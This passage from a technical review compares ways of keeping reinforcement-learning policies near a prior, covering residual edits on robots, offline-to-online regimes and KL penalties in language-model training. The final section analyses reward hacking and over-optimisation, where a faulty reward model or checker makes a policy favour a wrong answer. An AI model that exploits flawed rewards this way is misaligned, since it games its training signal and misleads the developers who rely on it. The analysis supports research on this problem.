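| Hand over a package and put it in a box | 23% | 64% | 343 attempts, about 76 min |

These are large gains for so little practice, though the robot still failed more than a third of the time. Ankile and colleagues say the main limitation is that the learned behaviour may stay close to the base policy, so the method can't discover fundamentally different strategies. They also see a benefit in this, because policies trained without a base became faster but too aggressive for a real robot.

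Something other than a tight edit limit can hold back a frozen base policy. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained edits of size at most 0.3 for a two-armed wheeled robot. A single edit network for the whole robot raised average success on three tasks from 39.2% to only 42.5%. Their full method reached 75.0% with the same limit and the same 25 to 40 minutes of practice per task.

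Most of that gain came from using separate edit networks for the wheels and the arms. When the wheels stop in a slightly different place, the arms have to reach differently, so the arms' network also receives the wheels' edit as input. On the two easier tasks, this change alone raised success from 50% to 85%. Teaching the critic to prefer an operator's corrections raised it to 92.5%. These figures come from 20 attempts per task, and Gong and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds.

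### What the critic needs in order to learn small edits

Policy Decorator needs more than a million steps of practice, too many for most real robots. In *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this to the critic. They studied edits to frozen base policies in simulation, with eight random seeds per experiment, and found two problems.

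One problem is that the critic starts with no information about the base policy, which is already competent, so its first estimates can push the edits in harmful directions. The remedy is to run the base policy alone before training starts, for 20,000 steps in most of the experiments, and store the results in the replay buffer. Without this data, the robot never learned the hardest task, inserting a peg from the side. Adding random exploration to this first phase did not help.

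Pretraining the critic on these records while the edit network stays fixed didn't help and often made learning slower. The cause is the entropy bonus. An edit network usually starts with almost no randomness, to avoid disturbing the base. If its edits have a standard deviation of 0.001 in each of seven dimensions, the average of log π is about 38. With α = 0.01, the bonus becomes a penalty of 0.38 per step, which adds up to about 38 over a long task at γ = 0.99. The most a robot can earn in the block task is 1, so the critic learns mostly about the penalty. Leaving out the bonus during pretraining avoids this problem, but then the critic has to change objectives when normal training begins.

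The other problem is the small scale of the edits. If the base policy's action is 0.80 and β is 0.1, the critic only receives actions from 0.70 to 0.90 in that state. It has to learn which of these similar actions is best, while the base policy's actions in different states vary over the whole range. Layer normalisation made the critic about twice as sensitive to the edits on the peg task, and the method worked well at every edit bound that Ma and colleagues tried, including 0.05.

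Their method, DAWN, consists of only these two changes, the initial records and the layer normalisation. It learned about five times as fast as earlier methods on average over six tasks, and reached 90% success on peg insertion about six times as fast as Policy Decorator. A good part of the slow learning seen with small edits therefore comes from a critic with too little information, and not only from staying near the base.

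### Updating the whole policy

The case against edits is that the base policy itself may need to change. OGPO (off-policy generative policy optimisation) instead trains every step of a flow policy to increase the critic's estimates, without backpropagating through the chain of steps.

The method treats the steps from noise to action as a short sequence of decisions and uses the critic's value estimate for the final action as the reward. For each state in a batch, the policy generates 32 actions, and each action's score is its estimate minus the group's average. With only three actions, estimated at 0.82, 0.90 and 0.05, the average would be 0.59 and the scores 0.23, 0.31 and −0.54. The update makes every step that led to the first two actions more likely and every step that led to the third less likely. A PPO-style clip keeps each update small. The method needs no new interaction with the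 environment for these updates, because the policy can generate any number of actions for a state already in the buffer.

In the main numerical result of *OGPO*, DPPO took about ten times as long as OGPO to reach the same success rates on fitting a square nut and on a long two-armed transport task. DPPO also updates the whole policy, but it can't reuse old experience.

The paper also compared OGPO with EXPO. All the methods started from base policies that succeeded at most half the time, and none could use the original demonstrations during practice. OGPO did much better than EXPO on the kitchen tasks and most of the arm tasks, where EXPO did poorly or was unstable. On the Adroit hand tasks, which gave frequent rewards in this comparison, EXPO did very well and OGPO was weaker.

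This is good evidence that edits work poorly when the base policy is weak and there are no demonstrations. It is less informative about EXPO's normal setup, which keeps demonstrations in the buffer and, according to the paper, can perform well. EXPO's own test without the original data used only two easy tasks, so the two sets of results are compatible.

Without a limit on its edits, OGPO exploited errors in its critic, especially when the critic had to work from camera images. On one image-based task, it learned well when the critic was given the objects' exact positions but failed when the critic had only the images. Its reward, a penalty of 1 for every step before success, also encouraged hurrying, and the policy's success rate fell at the start of online training on a task that needed precision.

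Two additions fixed most of this. One makes the policy imitate its own successful attempts while it learns from the critic. The other ignores an action's score unless all the critics agree on its sign, and then uses the score closest to zero. If three critics give scores of 0.10, 0.02 and 0.30, the policy learns from 0.02. If one of them gives −0.05 instead, it learns nothing from that action. So even a method designed to change the whole policy worked best with some pull towards behaviour that had succeeded before, although that behaviour came from the policy itself and not from a fixed prior.

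Generating 32 actions for every state may take too much computation for the largest robot policies, which have billions of parameters. EXPO needs only eight proposals per state, and its inventors have since applied it to a policy of that size.

### EXPO on real robots

*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) used the method to improve π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action model, on a real robot arm. The eight tasks include flipping a toy egg with a spatula, hanging up and plugging in a string of lights, putting a flower in a bottle and potting a pool ball. EXPO-FT makes a joint edit to the actions the robot will execute from each chunk, with β between 0.05 and 0.2 depending on the task. The base model keeps learning by imitation, except for its image encoder, which stays frozen.

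The final policies succeeded in all 30 test attempts on every task, after 14 to 35 minutes of online data (19.1 on average). The table gives the average number of successes out of 30. Two of the baselines ran on only four tasks.

| Method | All eight tasks | Four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations | 20.5 | 18.8 |
| HG-DAgger | 22.1 | 20.5 |
| DSRL | not tested | 19.0 |
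| HIL-SERL | not tested | 5.5 |
| EXPO-FT | 30.0 | 30.0 |

HG-DAgger imitates an operator's corrections and does not use rewards. DSRL keeps the base policy frozen and learns which starting noise to give it. HIL-SERL trains a small policy from scratch with an operator's help. HIL-SERL's low score is partly due to the short practice time, since with more data it picked up a cube in 27 of 30 attempts, up from none. On the pool shot, more data raised its successes only from 1 to 13.

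Thirty successes in a row don't prove that a policy never fails, because one that succeeds 95% of the time has about a 21% chance of the same result. But if the true success rate were 98% on every task, the chance of 240 successes in 240 attempts would be under 1%, so the policies must be very reliable, at least under the test conditions.

The 19.1 minutes don't include everything the robot needed. For each task, the researchers first recorded 10 to 40 demonstrations and fine-tuned the base model on them. During practice, an operator watched and took over when the robot needed correcting, often at first and eventually not at all. People also had to reset the scene between many attempts.

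Dong and colleagues repeated the training on cube picking and egg flipping with half as many operator interventions and with none. The policy still reached 30 out of 30 but needed substantially more practice, so the corrections explain part of the learning speed but not the final success rate. How the method uses the corrections also matters, because HG-DAgger learned from an operator's corrections too and did far worse.

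In the same experiments, a version with a frozen base model failed to reach 30 out of 30 with equal practice. Another version, whose base model started from random weights, did reach it, though more slowly. In these tests, letting the base learn mattered more for reliability than how good it was at the start. The operator's interventions may be part of the reason, because a correction can be much larger than β, and a base that imitates it moves the box to the corrected action in a single step. With a frozen base, the critic can learn that the correction was good, but the robot can't repeat it if it lies outside the box.

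## What staying close costs in exploration, and how the constraint is loosened

Bounding the edits speeds up learning if a good action lies within the bound, but makes success impossible if none does. An edit of up to β in either direction covers 2β of each dimension's range of 2, which is a fraction β. An action with *d* dimensions can therefore reach a fraction βᵈ of all possible actions, ignoring cases where the allowed edits would extend past the action limits.

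The table shows this calculation for the seven-dimensional arm. The last column gives the average number of random tries needed to come within 0.02 of a particular good action in every dimension, provided the whole target region lies inside the box.

| Edit bound β | Share of all actions | Random tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 in ten billion | 610 |
| 0.1 | 1 in ten million | 78,000 |
| 0.7 | 8% | 64 billion |
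| No bound | 100% | 780 billion |

A β of 0.05 makes a random search short when it would otherwise be hopeless. Even a β of 0.7 rules out 92% of actions, but it makes random search only 12 times faster. Real learners follow a critic instead of searching at random, so the differences are smaller in practice.

The volume of the box doesn't indicate where the good actions are. If the base policy is competent, they are probably close to the actions it proposes, and a small box loses little. Otherwise, the box may exclude them. Staying close to the base policy can also keep the robot out of states it would learn from, and can slow learning even when nothing is out of reach.

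### Good actions outside the box

A tight bound on action edits is hardest to justify when the base policy knows almost nothing about the task. Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, 2026) gave π0.5, the model that EXPO-FT improved, a single demonstration of each new task. Without the demonstration, the model never succeeded. Once trained to imitate it, the model usually approached the right object and tried the right steps in order, but often fumbled the grasp.

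Their method, MIDAS, freezes this clone and trains a small network through practice. The network takes the clone's proposed chunk as input and outputs the final chunk, so it can output any action in the range. Kowshik and colleagues drop the usual fixed bound for two reasons. First, one demonstration doesn't guarantee that a good action lies near the proposal. Second, a fixed bound allows the same size of correction in every state, although some states need a large correction and others need none.

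The network first learns to reproduce the clone's proposals, using the demonstration and 10,000 chunks from the clone's own attempts. After that, each update samples 16 candidates from the network, adds the clone's proposal, and keeps the eight with the highest estimates from the critic. It adjusts each of the eight in 30 small steps that follow the critic's gradient towards a higher estimate, then trains the network towards the best result. Since the clone may succeed in only 2–5% of attempts, a fifth of each training batch comes from successful attempts.

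The table shows success rates on two sets of simulated tasks, each averaged over three seeds.

| Method | LIBERO-Long, ten tasks | RoboCasa, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning one demonstration | 33.5% | 22.2% |
| Cloning its own successes as well | 39.0% | 34.0% |
| DSRL (choosing the starting noise) | 33.5% | 19.1% |
| DICE-RL | 89.3% | 69.3% |
| MIDAS | 91.2% | 89.3% |

No method ever succeeded on a fourth RoboCasa task, loading a dishwasher.

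Kowshik and colleagues did not compare MIDAS with and without a bound, so these results don't show that dropping the bound helped. DICE-RL, from *From Prior to Pro* (Sun and Song, 2026), adds penalised edits to a frozen base. In this comparison it also had a hard bound of 0.5, yet it nearly matched MIDAS on LIBERO-Long and learned faster on five of the ten tasks. Its lower RoboCasa average comes from one task, making coffee, where its mean of 19.3% and standard deviation of 33.5 are consistent with one seed reaching 58% and two failing completely. Kowshik and colleagues suspect the difference there comes from how MIDAS stores its successes.

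In the experiment that came closest to testing the constraint, a permanent penalty for departing from successful attempts lowered MIDAS's success rate on one task, placing two coffee pots on a stove.

At one critical moment in a simulated task, MIDAS's actions were 4.54 away from the nearest of the clone's samples, compared with 0.11 for cloning successes and 0.02 for DSRL. An action chunk in this task has 70 numbers, so an edit that changes each number by at most β = 0.05 could move the chunk no further than 0.05 × √70 = 0.42, too little to reach MIDAS's actions from any of those samples.

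However, the gripper alone could account for most of this distance. If its command is either −1 or 1, closing it five steps earlier changes five numbers by 2 each, a distance of √20 ≈ 4.47. It might be enough to keep the arm's movements close to the proposal and leave the gripper unconstrained.

When Kowshik and colleagues tested MIDAS on a real two-armed robot, they limited the change in each joint to 0.2 radians and put no limit on the grippers. After five to six hours of practice, success rose from 40% to 67% on sorting two blocks and from 27% to 80% on putting a knife and a doughnut on a plate, with 15 test attempts per policy. The best hardware evidence for MIDAS therefore comes from a version that limits changes to the joints.

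### Actions the base policy never proposes

A learner that chooses among the base policy's proposals needs at least one of them to be good. A cloned base policy may not propose a good action even when the demonstrator sometimes took one. If an operator takes an action on 2% of visits to a state and the recordings contain 20 visits, there is a 67% chance that the action never appears in them. A clone that reproduces the recorded frequencies then gives the action a probability of 0, so a learner practising with that clone never finds out what the action does.

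Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, construct problems in which this happens at least half the time when demonstrations are scarce. When it does, no policy within the clone's support comes close to matching the demonstrator. Adding random actions in every state would fill the gaps but make the policy worse where the clone is already right.

Their method, PostBC, adds variety where the data are thin. For problems with a limited number of states and actions, it mixes the clone with a policy that gives each action the probability

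(times recorded + 1) / (visits to the state + number of possible actions).

With four possible actions, this second policy gives an unrecorded action a probability of 1/24, or about 4%, after 20 visits, but only 0.1% after 1,000. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that mixing a small share of this policy into the clone preserves the clone's performance guarantee, up to a constant factor, and covers the demonstrator's actions almost as well as any method with that guarantee can. To preserve the guarantee with uniform noise, the amount of noise must shrink almost in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations.

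For robots, PostBC trains an ensemble of networks, each on a resampled copy of the demonstrations. It then adds noise to the recorded actions, about as large as the disagreement between the networks' predictions, and trains a diffusion policy on the result.

Wagenmaker and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated kitchen tasks. They had each policy make 2,000 attempts per task, trained a critic on the results, and used the critic to choose among the policy's proposals.

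| Pretraining | Success before practice | Success after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 22.2% | 36.3% |
| Cloning with equal noise everywhere | 20.9% | 47.6% |
| PostBC | 23.5% | 63.4% |

The policies had almost equal success rates before practice, so those rates were a poor guide to how much each would improve. On a real robot arm, with ten demonstrations and 100 practice attempts per task, the clone went from 3 to 5 successes out of 20 at putting corn in a pot, while PostBC went from 7 to 13. PostBC's advantage was smaller on some single-task benchmarks, such as fitting a square nut onto a rod, where the clone finished at 54.4% and PostBC at 56.8%.

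One would expect the added variety to help by making the collected data more informative. Wagenmaker and colleagues tested this on a cube-lifting task by using one policy to collect the critic's data and another to propose actions afterwards.

| Policy that practised | Policy that proposed actions afterwards | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | Clone | 68.1% |
| Clone | PostBC | 82.7% |
| PostBC | Clone | 29.4% |
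| PostBC | PostBC | 81.3% |

The gain came from having more actions to choose from at the end, and the clone's data were just as useful for training the critic. The result comes from only one task, but it suggests that a narrow base policy can limit final performance even when practice provides enough data.

### States from which the policy never succeeds

A policy can have a good average success rate and still fail every time from certain starting positions. If only success is rewarded, a learner that stays close to the policy gets no reward to learn from when it practises from those positions.

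Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, measured this with pass@k, which researchers also use to test language models that write code. The policy makes *k* attempts from each starting position, and pass@k is the share of positions with at least one success. If *q* is the chance of success in one attempt from a given position, then

pass@k = average over positions of 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

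Suppose one policy has a success probability of *q* = 0.5 from every position. Its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@32 is almost 100%. A second policy always succeeds from 55% of positions and never from the rest, so its pass@1 and pass@32 are both 55%. The second policy performs slightly better without further training, but the first has much more to gain from it.

Cloning for longer tends to turn a policy of the first kind into one of the second. Sun and colleagues saw this both in diffusion policies trained on single tasks and in π0.5 trained on 65 kitchen tasks. The larger *k* was, the earlier pass@k peaked, and pass@32 could fall while pass@1 was still improving. The policy became more reliable from positions where it already did well, but lost any chance it had of succeeding from harder ones.

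Overfitting seems to be the cause. When the researchers trained two policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations, the policies' predictions for new observations first became more alike and then diverged, as each policy fitted the details of its own demonstrations.

They then compared an earlier and a later checkpoint with similar pass@1. The earlier one, which had the higher pass@32, led to better results with DICE-RL, OGPO and supervised training on new demonstrations. It also did better when they retrained each policy on its own successes, reaching a pass@1 of 37.1% against 32.1% on a threading task and 55.8% against 50.2% on clearing away a mug.

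A critic trained on the earlier checkpoint's attempts was also slightly better at telling which of two actions was more likely to succeed. It was right 53.4% of the time on threading, against 52.1%, and 58.9% on the mug task, against 54.7%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so critics can be inaccurate even with better data.

The best checkpoint to start reinforcement learning from depends on how much training will follow. A much earlier checkpoint with a lower pass@1 sometimes overtook the others, but only after a lot of training.

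Measuring pass@k on a real robot would take far too many attempts, so Sun and colleagues sample many actions for each held-out observation and compare them with the recorded action. The smallest errors indicate whether the policy can still produce a good action, and the larger ones indicate how reliably it does so. They score each checkpoint by the worse of these two measures and choose the one with the best score. For a real robot that pushes a T-shaped block, this method selected the checkpoint from epoch 46 of 200. In tests from 20 starting positions, that checkpoint beat the final one by 10 points on pass@1 and 20 points on pass@5.

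Sun and colleagues also tested PostBC, which preserved pass@10 better than ordinary cloning but lowered pass@1 on some tasks. This conflicts with Wagenmaker and colleagues' finding that PostBC doesn't harm initial performance. PostBC probably lowered pass@1 because an action with added noise may no longer suit the camera image recorded with it. Sun and colleagues got better results by training a second model to generate matching pairs of observations and actions, which usually preserved both pass@1 and pass@10.

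Allowing larger edits doesn't by itself take a robot to new states. MIDAS had no hard bound on its edits in simulation, but it always practised from nearly the same arrangement of objects. When Kowshik and colleagues moved the objects by up to 5 centimetres on three tasks, MIDAS succeeded 63.6% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the clone it started from. With shifts of up to 20 centimetres, it succeeded 14.2% of the time, while a clone trained on 50 human demonstrations reached 24.7%. When two objects swapped places, MIDAS failed every time on all five tasks.

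### Slow adaptation

A penalty can hold a policy back even when it rules out no actions. In *Beyond Imitation*, Sheng, Bai and colleagues (2026) improved a pretrained diffusion policy that plans paths for a wheeled robot in simulated homes. The policy generates 16 paths for each observation. A formula scores each path on progress towards the goal, collisions and smoothness, and training makes the paths that score above the group's average more likely.

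Researchers commonly add a KL penalty for departing from the pretrained policy. Sheng and colleagues set it to zero and report that this improved performance. They think the penalty had kept the policy from adjusting to arrangements of obstacles that were rare in its training data. Their complete method raised success in unseen homes from 52.0% to 58.7%, though that gain also reflects their other changes.

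PPO-style clipping limited each update to the policy, and the researchers froze the vision system and the lower layers, so only 6.8% of the parameters could change. The result therefore suggests only that a KL penalty can be unnecessary when other limits are in place.

### Three regimes

Li, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, ask which part of the prior a learner should stay close to, the pretrained policy or the dataset. They start by comparing the pretrained policy's return with the average return in the dataset. Let *P* be the higher of the two. They then define

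stability = lowest return during online training − *P*,

plasticity = highest return during online training − lowest return.

Adding these up gives

highest return = *P* + stability + plasticity.

For example, if *P* is 0.6 and the policy first drops to 0.4 and then climbs to 0.9, stability is −0.2 and plasticity is 0.5. The sum is true by definition, so it is not an explanation by itself. The names can also be misleading. A policy that starts at 0.8, collapses to 0.1 and never recovers has a plasticity of 0.7 without having learned anything. And if the policy starts at 0.1 while the dataset averages 0.9, stability is at most −0.8 before training begins.

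The testable rule is that if the pretrained policy beats the dataset's average (the "superior" regime), the learner should preserve the policy. If the policy falls short of that average (the "inferior" regime), the learner should keep training on the dataset. If the two are about equal (the "comparable" regime), either approach should work.

Li and colleagues tested this rule on 21 D4RL datasets, covering walking robots, mazes, a simulated hand and a kitchen. They pretrained on each dataset with Cal-QL, ReBRAC and behaviour cloning separately, which gave 63 settings, and ran every experiment with ten seeds. They assigned each setting to a regime using a statistical test, ignoring differences under 0.05.

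For each setting, they compared the better of two ways of preserving the policy with the better of two ways of using the dataset. To preserve the policy, they either let it collect 5,000 steps of new data before any updates or kept the constraint from offline training. Both ways of using the dataset draw half of each training batch from it, and one also resets the networks to random weights.

| Better approach in practice | Superior | Comparable | Inferior |
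|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving the policy | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| No clear difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Using the dataset | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The rule was right in 45 of the 63 settings and predicted the opposite of the result in only 3. In the other 15, it predicted a difference where there was none, or no difference where there was one. Always preserving the policy would have been right in 27 settings and always using the dataset in 25, so the rule improves on always using the same method. In the comparable regime it was right in only 2 of 8 settings, although the gaps there were mostly small.

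This is a plausible explanation for two puzzling results. WSRL (warm-start reinforcement learning) starts online training from the pretrained policy and discards the dataset, while RLPD starts from random weights and draws half of each batch from the dataset. WSRL did far better than RLPD on one large AntMaze task, but far worse on a task where a simulated hand had to relocate a ball for a sparse reward.

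Most maze recordings don't head for the test goal, so a policy that joins parts of different recordings can easily beat their average. That would put the maze in the superior regime, where discarding the data does little harm. Li and colleagues note that near-expert data with sparse rewards often lead to the inferior regime. If the ball task belongs there, WSRL discards data that are better than the pretrained policy it keeps.

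The study also measured how much a constraint lowers returns during online training. The table gives average normalised returns after 500,000 steps. "Gain" is the highest return minus *P*.

| Method | Stability, superior | Plasticity, superior | Gain, superior | Gain, inferior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain online training from the pretrained policy | −0.40 | 0.83 | 0.43 | −0.22 |
| Collecting new data first | −0.39 | 0.87 | 0.47 | −0.18 |
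| Keeping the offline constraint | −0.20 | 0.52 | 0.32 | −0.39 |
| Replaying the dataset | −0.38 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Replaying the dataset after a reset | −0.62 | 1.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Keeping the constraint and replaying the dataset | −0.12 | 0.39 | 0.27 | −0.17 |

In the superior regime, keeping the offline constraint halved the average drop in performance but reduced the gain by about a quarter. Collecting new data first worked better than keeping the constraint in 27 of the 32 settings. The constraint did better in the other five, where the pretrained policy was already close to optimal. Results varied widely between settings, so these averages are only a rough guide. If each bad attempt could break something, the smaller drop might still be worth the lost improvement.

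In the inferior regime, starting again from random weights worked best on average. Apparently, the pretrained networks had learned little of use and had become harder to train. Replaying the dataset also kept the critic's estimates from diverging in this regime.

Applying the rule requires running the pretrained policy a few times. Using the critic's estimates instead of returns gave the right answer in only 51% of settings and the opposite answer in 30%. The average return can also mislead. A dataset with one perfect run and 99 random ones has a low average, so the rule would recommend preserving almost any decent policy, even though the perfect run may be more useful to learn from. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture coverage, which also matters.

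### Loosening the constraint during training

One can loosen the constraint by reducing the penalty over time. Beeson and Montana (2022), in *Improving TD3-BC*, train with TD3+BC as usual, then continue training while gradually weakening the cloning term. If the slope of the critic's estimate stays the same, cutting that term's weight to a tenth moves the policy ten times as far from a recorded action, for example 0.5 away instead of 0.05. Continuing offline improved on TD3+BC and matched or beat more complicated methods, and the same idea gave stable improvement online. But a schedule loosens the constraint in every state at once, including states where the critic is still wrong.

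PROTO (2023) moves the reference instead. It penalises the KL divergence from a slowly updated copy of the learner's own policy, which starts as the pretrained policy. To see the effect, suppose that the reference jumps to the new policy after each round and the critic stays the same. After one round, the best policy is the same as with a fixed KL penalty of weight α, and after *n* rounds it is proportional to

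μ(*a*) exp(*nQ*/α).

This is the same as dividing the penalty's weight by *n*. As with PPO, the small changes add up without limit. In the block task with α = 1, the policy goes right 51.5% of the time after one round and 99.97% after 100.

Critic errors build up in the same way. If the critic assigns a value of 5.00 to driving into the block, the policy does so 56% of the time after one round and 99% after two. Online, the robot's experience would soon reveal the mistake, so a moving reference makes much more sense in online training than on a fixed dataset. In its tests on D4RL, PROTO was stable early in training and had better final results than the methods it was compared with.

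*Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Dodeja et al., 2025) also makes edits depend on the base policy's uncertainty, concentrating exploration in states where that uncertainty is high. For the block task, this might mean leaving the approach unchanged and exploring at the moment of contact. On simulated arm and kitchen tasks, the method learned faster than other ways of editing a base policy. However, it depends on the base policy being uncertain where its actions need correcting, and a clone of a single demonstration can be wrong even where its uncertainty is low.

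DICE-RL decides state by state whether to apply its penalty, based on what the robot has achieved so far. The edit network adds a correction to the proposal of a frozen diffusion or flow policy, and training penalises the correction's squared size. A filter removes the penalty only when both of these conditions hold:

*Q*(*s*, edited action) ≥ *Q*(*s*, original action),

*Q*(*s*, edited action) − *G*(*s*) ≤ ε.

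Here *G*(*s*) estimates the return from that state, based on completed attempts in the replay buffer, and ε is a small negative number. So the critic has to predict an improvement, and the predicted value has to be slightly below the return the robot has already achieved from that state.

Suppose the original action has an estimate of 0.60, the edited one has 0.75, and ε is −0.05. If an attempt from this state earned 0.90, the edited action's estimate minus that return is −0.15, which is below ε, so the filter lifts the penalty. The penalty stays if the attempt failed and earned 0, or if the critic assigns the edited action an impossible value of 5.00. A high enough estimate can still outweigh the penalty, as in TD3+BC, so the filter reduces the risk from critic errors without removing it. Even an edit that really would do better than anything the robot has achieved from that state keeps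 its penalty until an attempt succeeds.

Sun and Song tested DICE-RL on four simulated arm tasks with five seeds. On the tool-hanging task, it raised success from 45% to over 90% in about 2,000 attempts, starting from a policy cloned from 50 demonstrations. EXPO and ResFiT were competitive on the two easier tasks but collapsed on the two longer ones, possibly because they had no penalty for moving away from the base policy. Removing the filter generally slowed learning and lowered the best performance.

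DICE-RL lifts its penalty once an improvement has some support, which may explain why its results seem to conflict with those of MIDAS, where a permanent imitation penalty did harm. Keeping the policy close to its old behaviour seems most useful while the critic is unreliable.

DICE-RL mainly makes existing behaviour more reliable. Sun and Song found that its actions became less varied where their estimated value rose most, such as when the robot inserted a part. The quality of the proposals therefore still matters. On a two-armed transport task, demonstrations from several operators gave a better initial policy than those from skilled operators, but a worse policy after practice. The data from several operators led to more varied failures, which are harder for a small edit network to correct.

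### Planning where to explore

These methods all change how far a robot may depart from its prior, but they don't determine the direction. In the earlier example, an edit of 0.1 in the same direction at every step moved the hand 1 millimetre per step, or 5 centimetres in 50 steps. If each edit instead goes left or right at random, the hand typically ends up only about √50 ≈ 7 millimetres from where it would have been. Both sequences of edits stay within the same bound, so reaching a new state can depend more on coordinating small edits than on making larger ones.

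*Planning to Go Out-of-Distribution in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (McInroe, Jelley and colleagues, 2023) treats exploration as a question of how to use a limited number of online steps. Its method drops the constraint and uses a learned model of the environment to plan several steps ahead, looking for plans that lead to states and actions the behaviour policy was unlikely to visit but where the predicted reward is fairly high. It leaves the reward unchanged because novelty bonuses made training less stable. On several simulated control tasks, the method improved returns during online training and avoided the poor final policies that some other methods reached.

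A weakness of this approach is that the model must predict what happens where data are sparse. Leaving out the constraint on a real robot also leads to more failed attempts, which may be unacceptable even if the final policy is better.

People can do some of the planning by choosing where practice starts. In a further experiment, Kowshik and colleagues let MIDAS practise with objects shifted by up to 5 centimetres, then 10, then 20, widening the range each time success passed 60%. On two tasks, this raised average success at 10 centimetres from 18.3% to 52.0% without new demonstrations. A policy cloned from 50 demonstrations reached 72.3%. Some of the gain may come from the extra practice, since the comparison policy had less.

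## Language models: staying near the reference model, and wrong rewards

A language model is also a policy, whose state is the prompt plus the text so far and whose action is the next token. The reward usually comes only when the answer is complete. Developers start reinforcement learning from a model that already writes well, and often penalise it for moving away from a frozen copy, called the reference model. Robot policies are kept close to a prior mainly because the critic's value estimates are unreliable for unfamiliar actions, but with language models the reward itself is often wrong, and staying close protects less reliably against that.

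### How the penalty enters training

For each prompt, training maximises

average reward − λ × *D*(π‖π_ref),

where the average runs over the answers that the model π writes. A larger λ keeps the model closer to the reference, the opposite of λ in TD3+BC. (Many papers call this weight β.)

The reward usually comes from one of two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. In maths and programming, a program can often check the answer and give a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

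The KL divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, so training can penalize it token by token. In PPO-style training, the penalty at each token is λ log(π/π_ref). If the model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.2, the penalty is 1.1λ. The reward for the answer is given at the last token, and a critic learns to predict the total, including the penalties.

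GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of four is correct, it scores 1.73 and the others score −0.58. The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss. Both methods also limit the size of each update, but only the KL penalty measures distance from the reference model.

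### Critic errors and reward errors

In the block task, practice would correct a critic that overvalues knocking the block off the table. Now suppose the critic is accurate, but the reward is based on a camera image and equals 1 whenever no block is visible outside the target area. Knocking the block to the floor then earns 1 every time, so more practice makes the arm better at doing that.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) places RLHF in the second category. RLHF trains on the model's own fresh answers, so it accurately estimates which answers earn more reward, but the reward is always somewhat wrong because of limited data and human biases. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes the same distinction between its problem and offline learning, where the difficulty is poor coverage.

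Staying close to the reference model can help when either the critic or the reward is wrong, because critics and reward models both tend to be most accurate on the kind of text they learned from. But new experience corrects only the critic, while correcting the reward takes new human judgements or a better checker.

### One answer in a million

The best policy under a KL penalty has the same form as for the weighted recordings in the section on TD3+BC:

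π(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/λ) / *Z*.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose an answer has a probability of one in a million under the reference model, and a flaw in the reward model makes its reward 10 higher than that of any other answer. At λ = 1, the formula multiplies its probability by exp(10), or about 22,000, relative to the other answers.

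| λ | Probability of the rare answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015% |
| 1 | 2.2% |
| 0.8 | 21% |
| 0.72 | 52% |
| 0.6 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% |

The change happens abruptly near λ = 0.72, where 10/λ equals the natural logarithm of a million. If a developer halved λ from 1 to 0.5 to speed up learning, the model would go from giving the bad answer occasionally to giving it almost every time.

A model that always gives the rare answer has a KL divergence of log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats from the reference (nats are the units when the logarithm is natural). This total is the same however long the answer is, so over 500 tokens it averages less than 0.03 nats per token. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), most of the fine-tuning runs stayed within 0.3 nats per token. Over 500 tokens, that limit would allow 150 nats, more than ten times what the rare answer requires.

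The same thing can happen with a bounded reward. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) used rewards of 0 and 1 with λ = 0.05. Since 1/0.05 = 20, an accepted answer's weight is multiplied by e^20, the same factor as for the rare answer at λ = 0.5. If a checker wrongly accepts a one-in-a-million answer and rejects everything else, the best policy gives that answer 99.8% of the time. But if half of the reference model's answers are correct, their weights are multiplied by the same factor, and the faulty answer's probability only rises to two in a million. So the danger is greatest on problems that the model can't otherwise solve.

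The formula describes the best policy, which training may never reach. If training samples 16 answers to this prompt, the chance that the rare one is among them is 0.0016%. This low chance offers some protection, but less if there are many such answers, or if partly faulty answers get enough reward to lead the model towards the worst ones.

### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model moves away from its starting point. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores served as the "true" reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on these labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller reward models.

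The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. With *d* = √KL, the gain in true reward under reinforcement learning followed

*d*(*a* − *b* log *d*),

where *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1). If *a*/*b* is 2, the peak comes at about 7 nats, and if it is 3, at about 55. Larger reward models and more comparison data gave better true scores. Larger language models did not over-optimise more, and their true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

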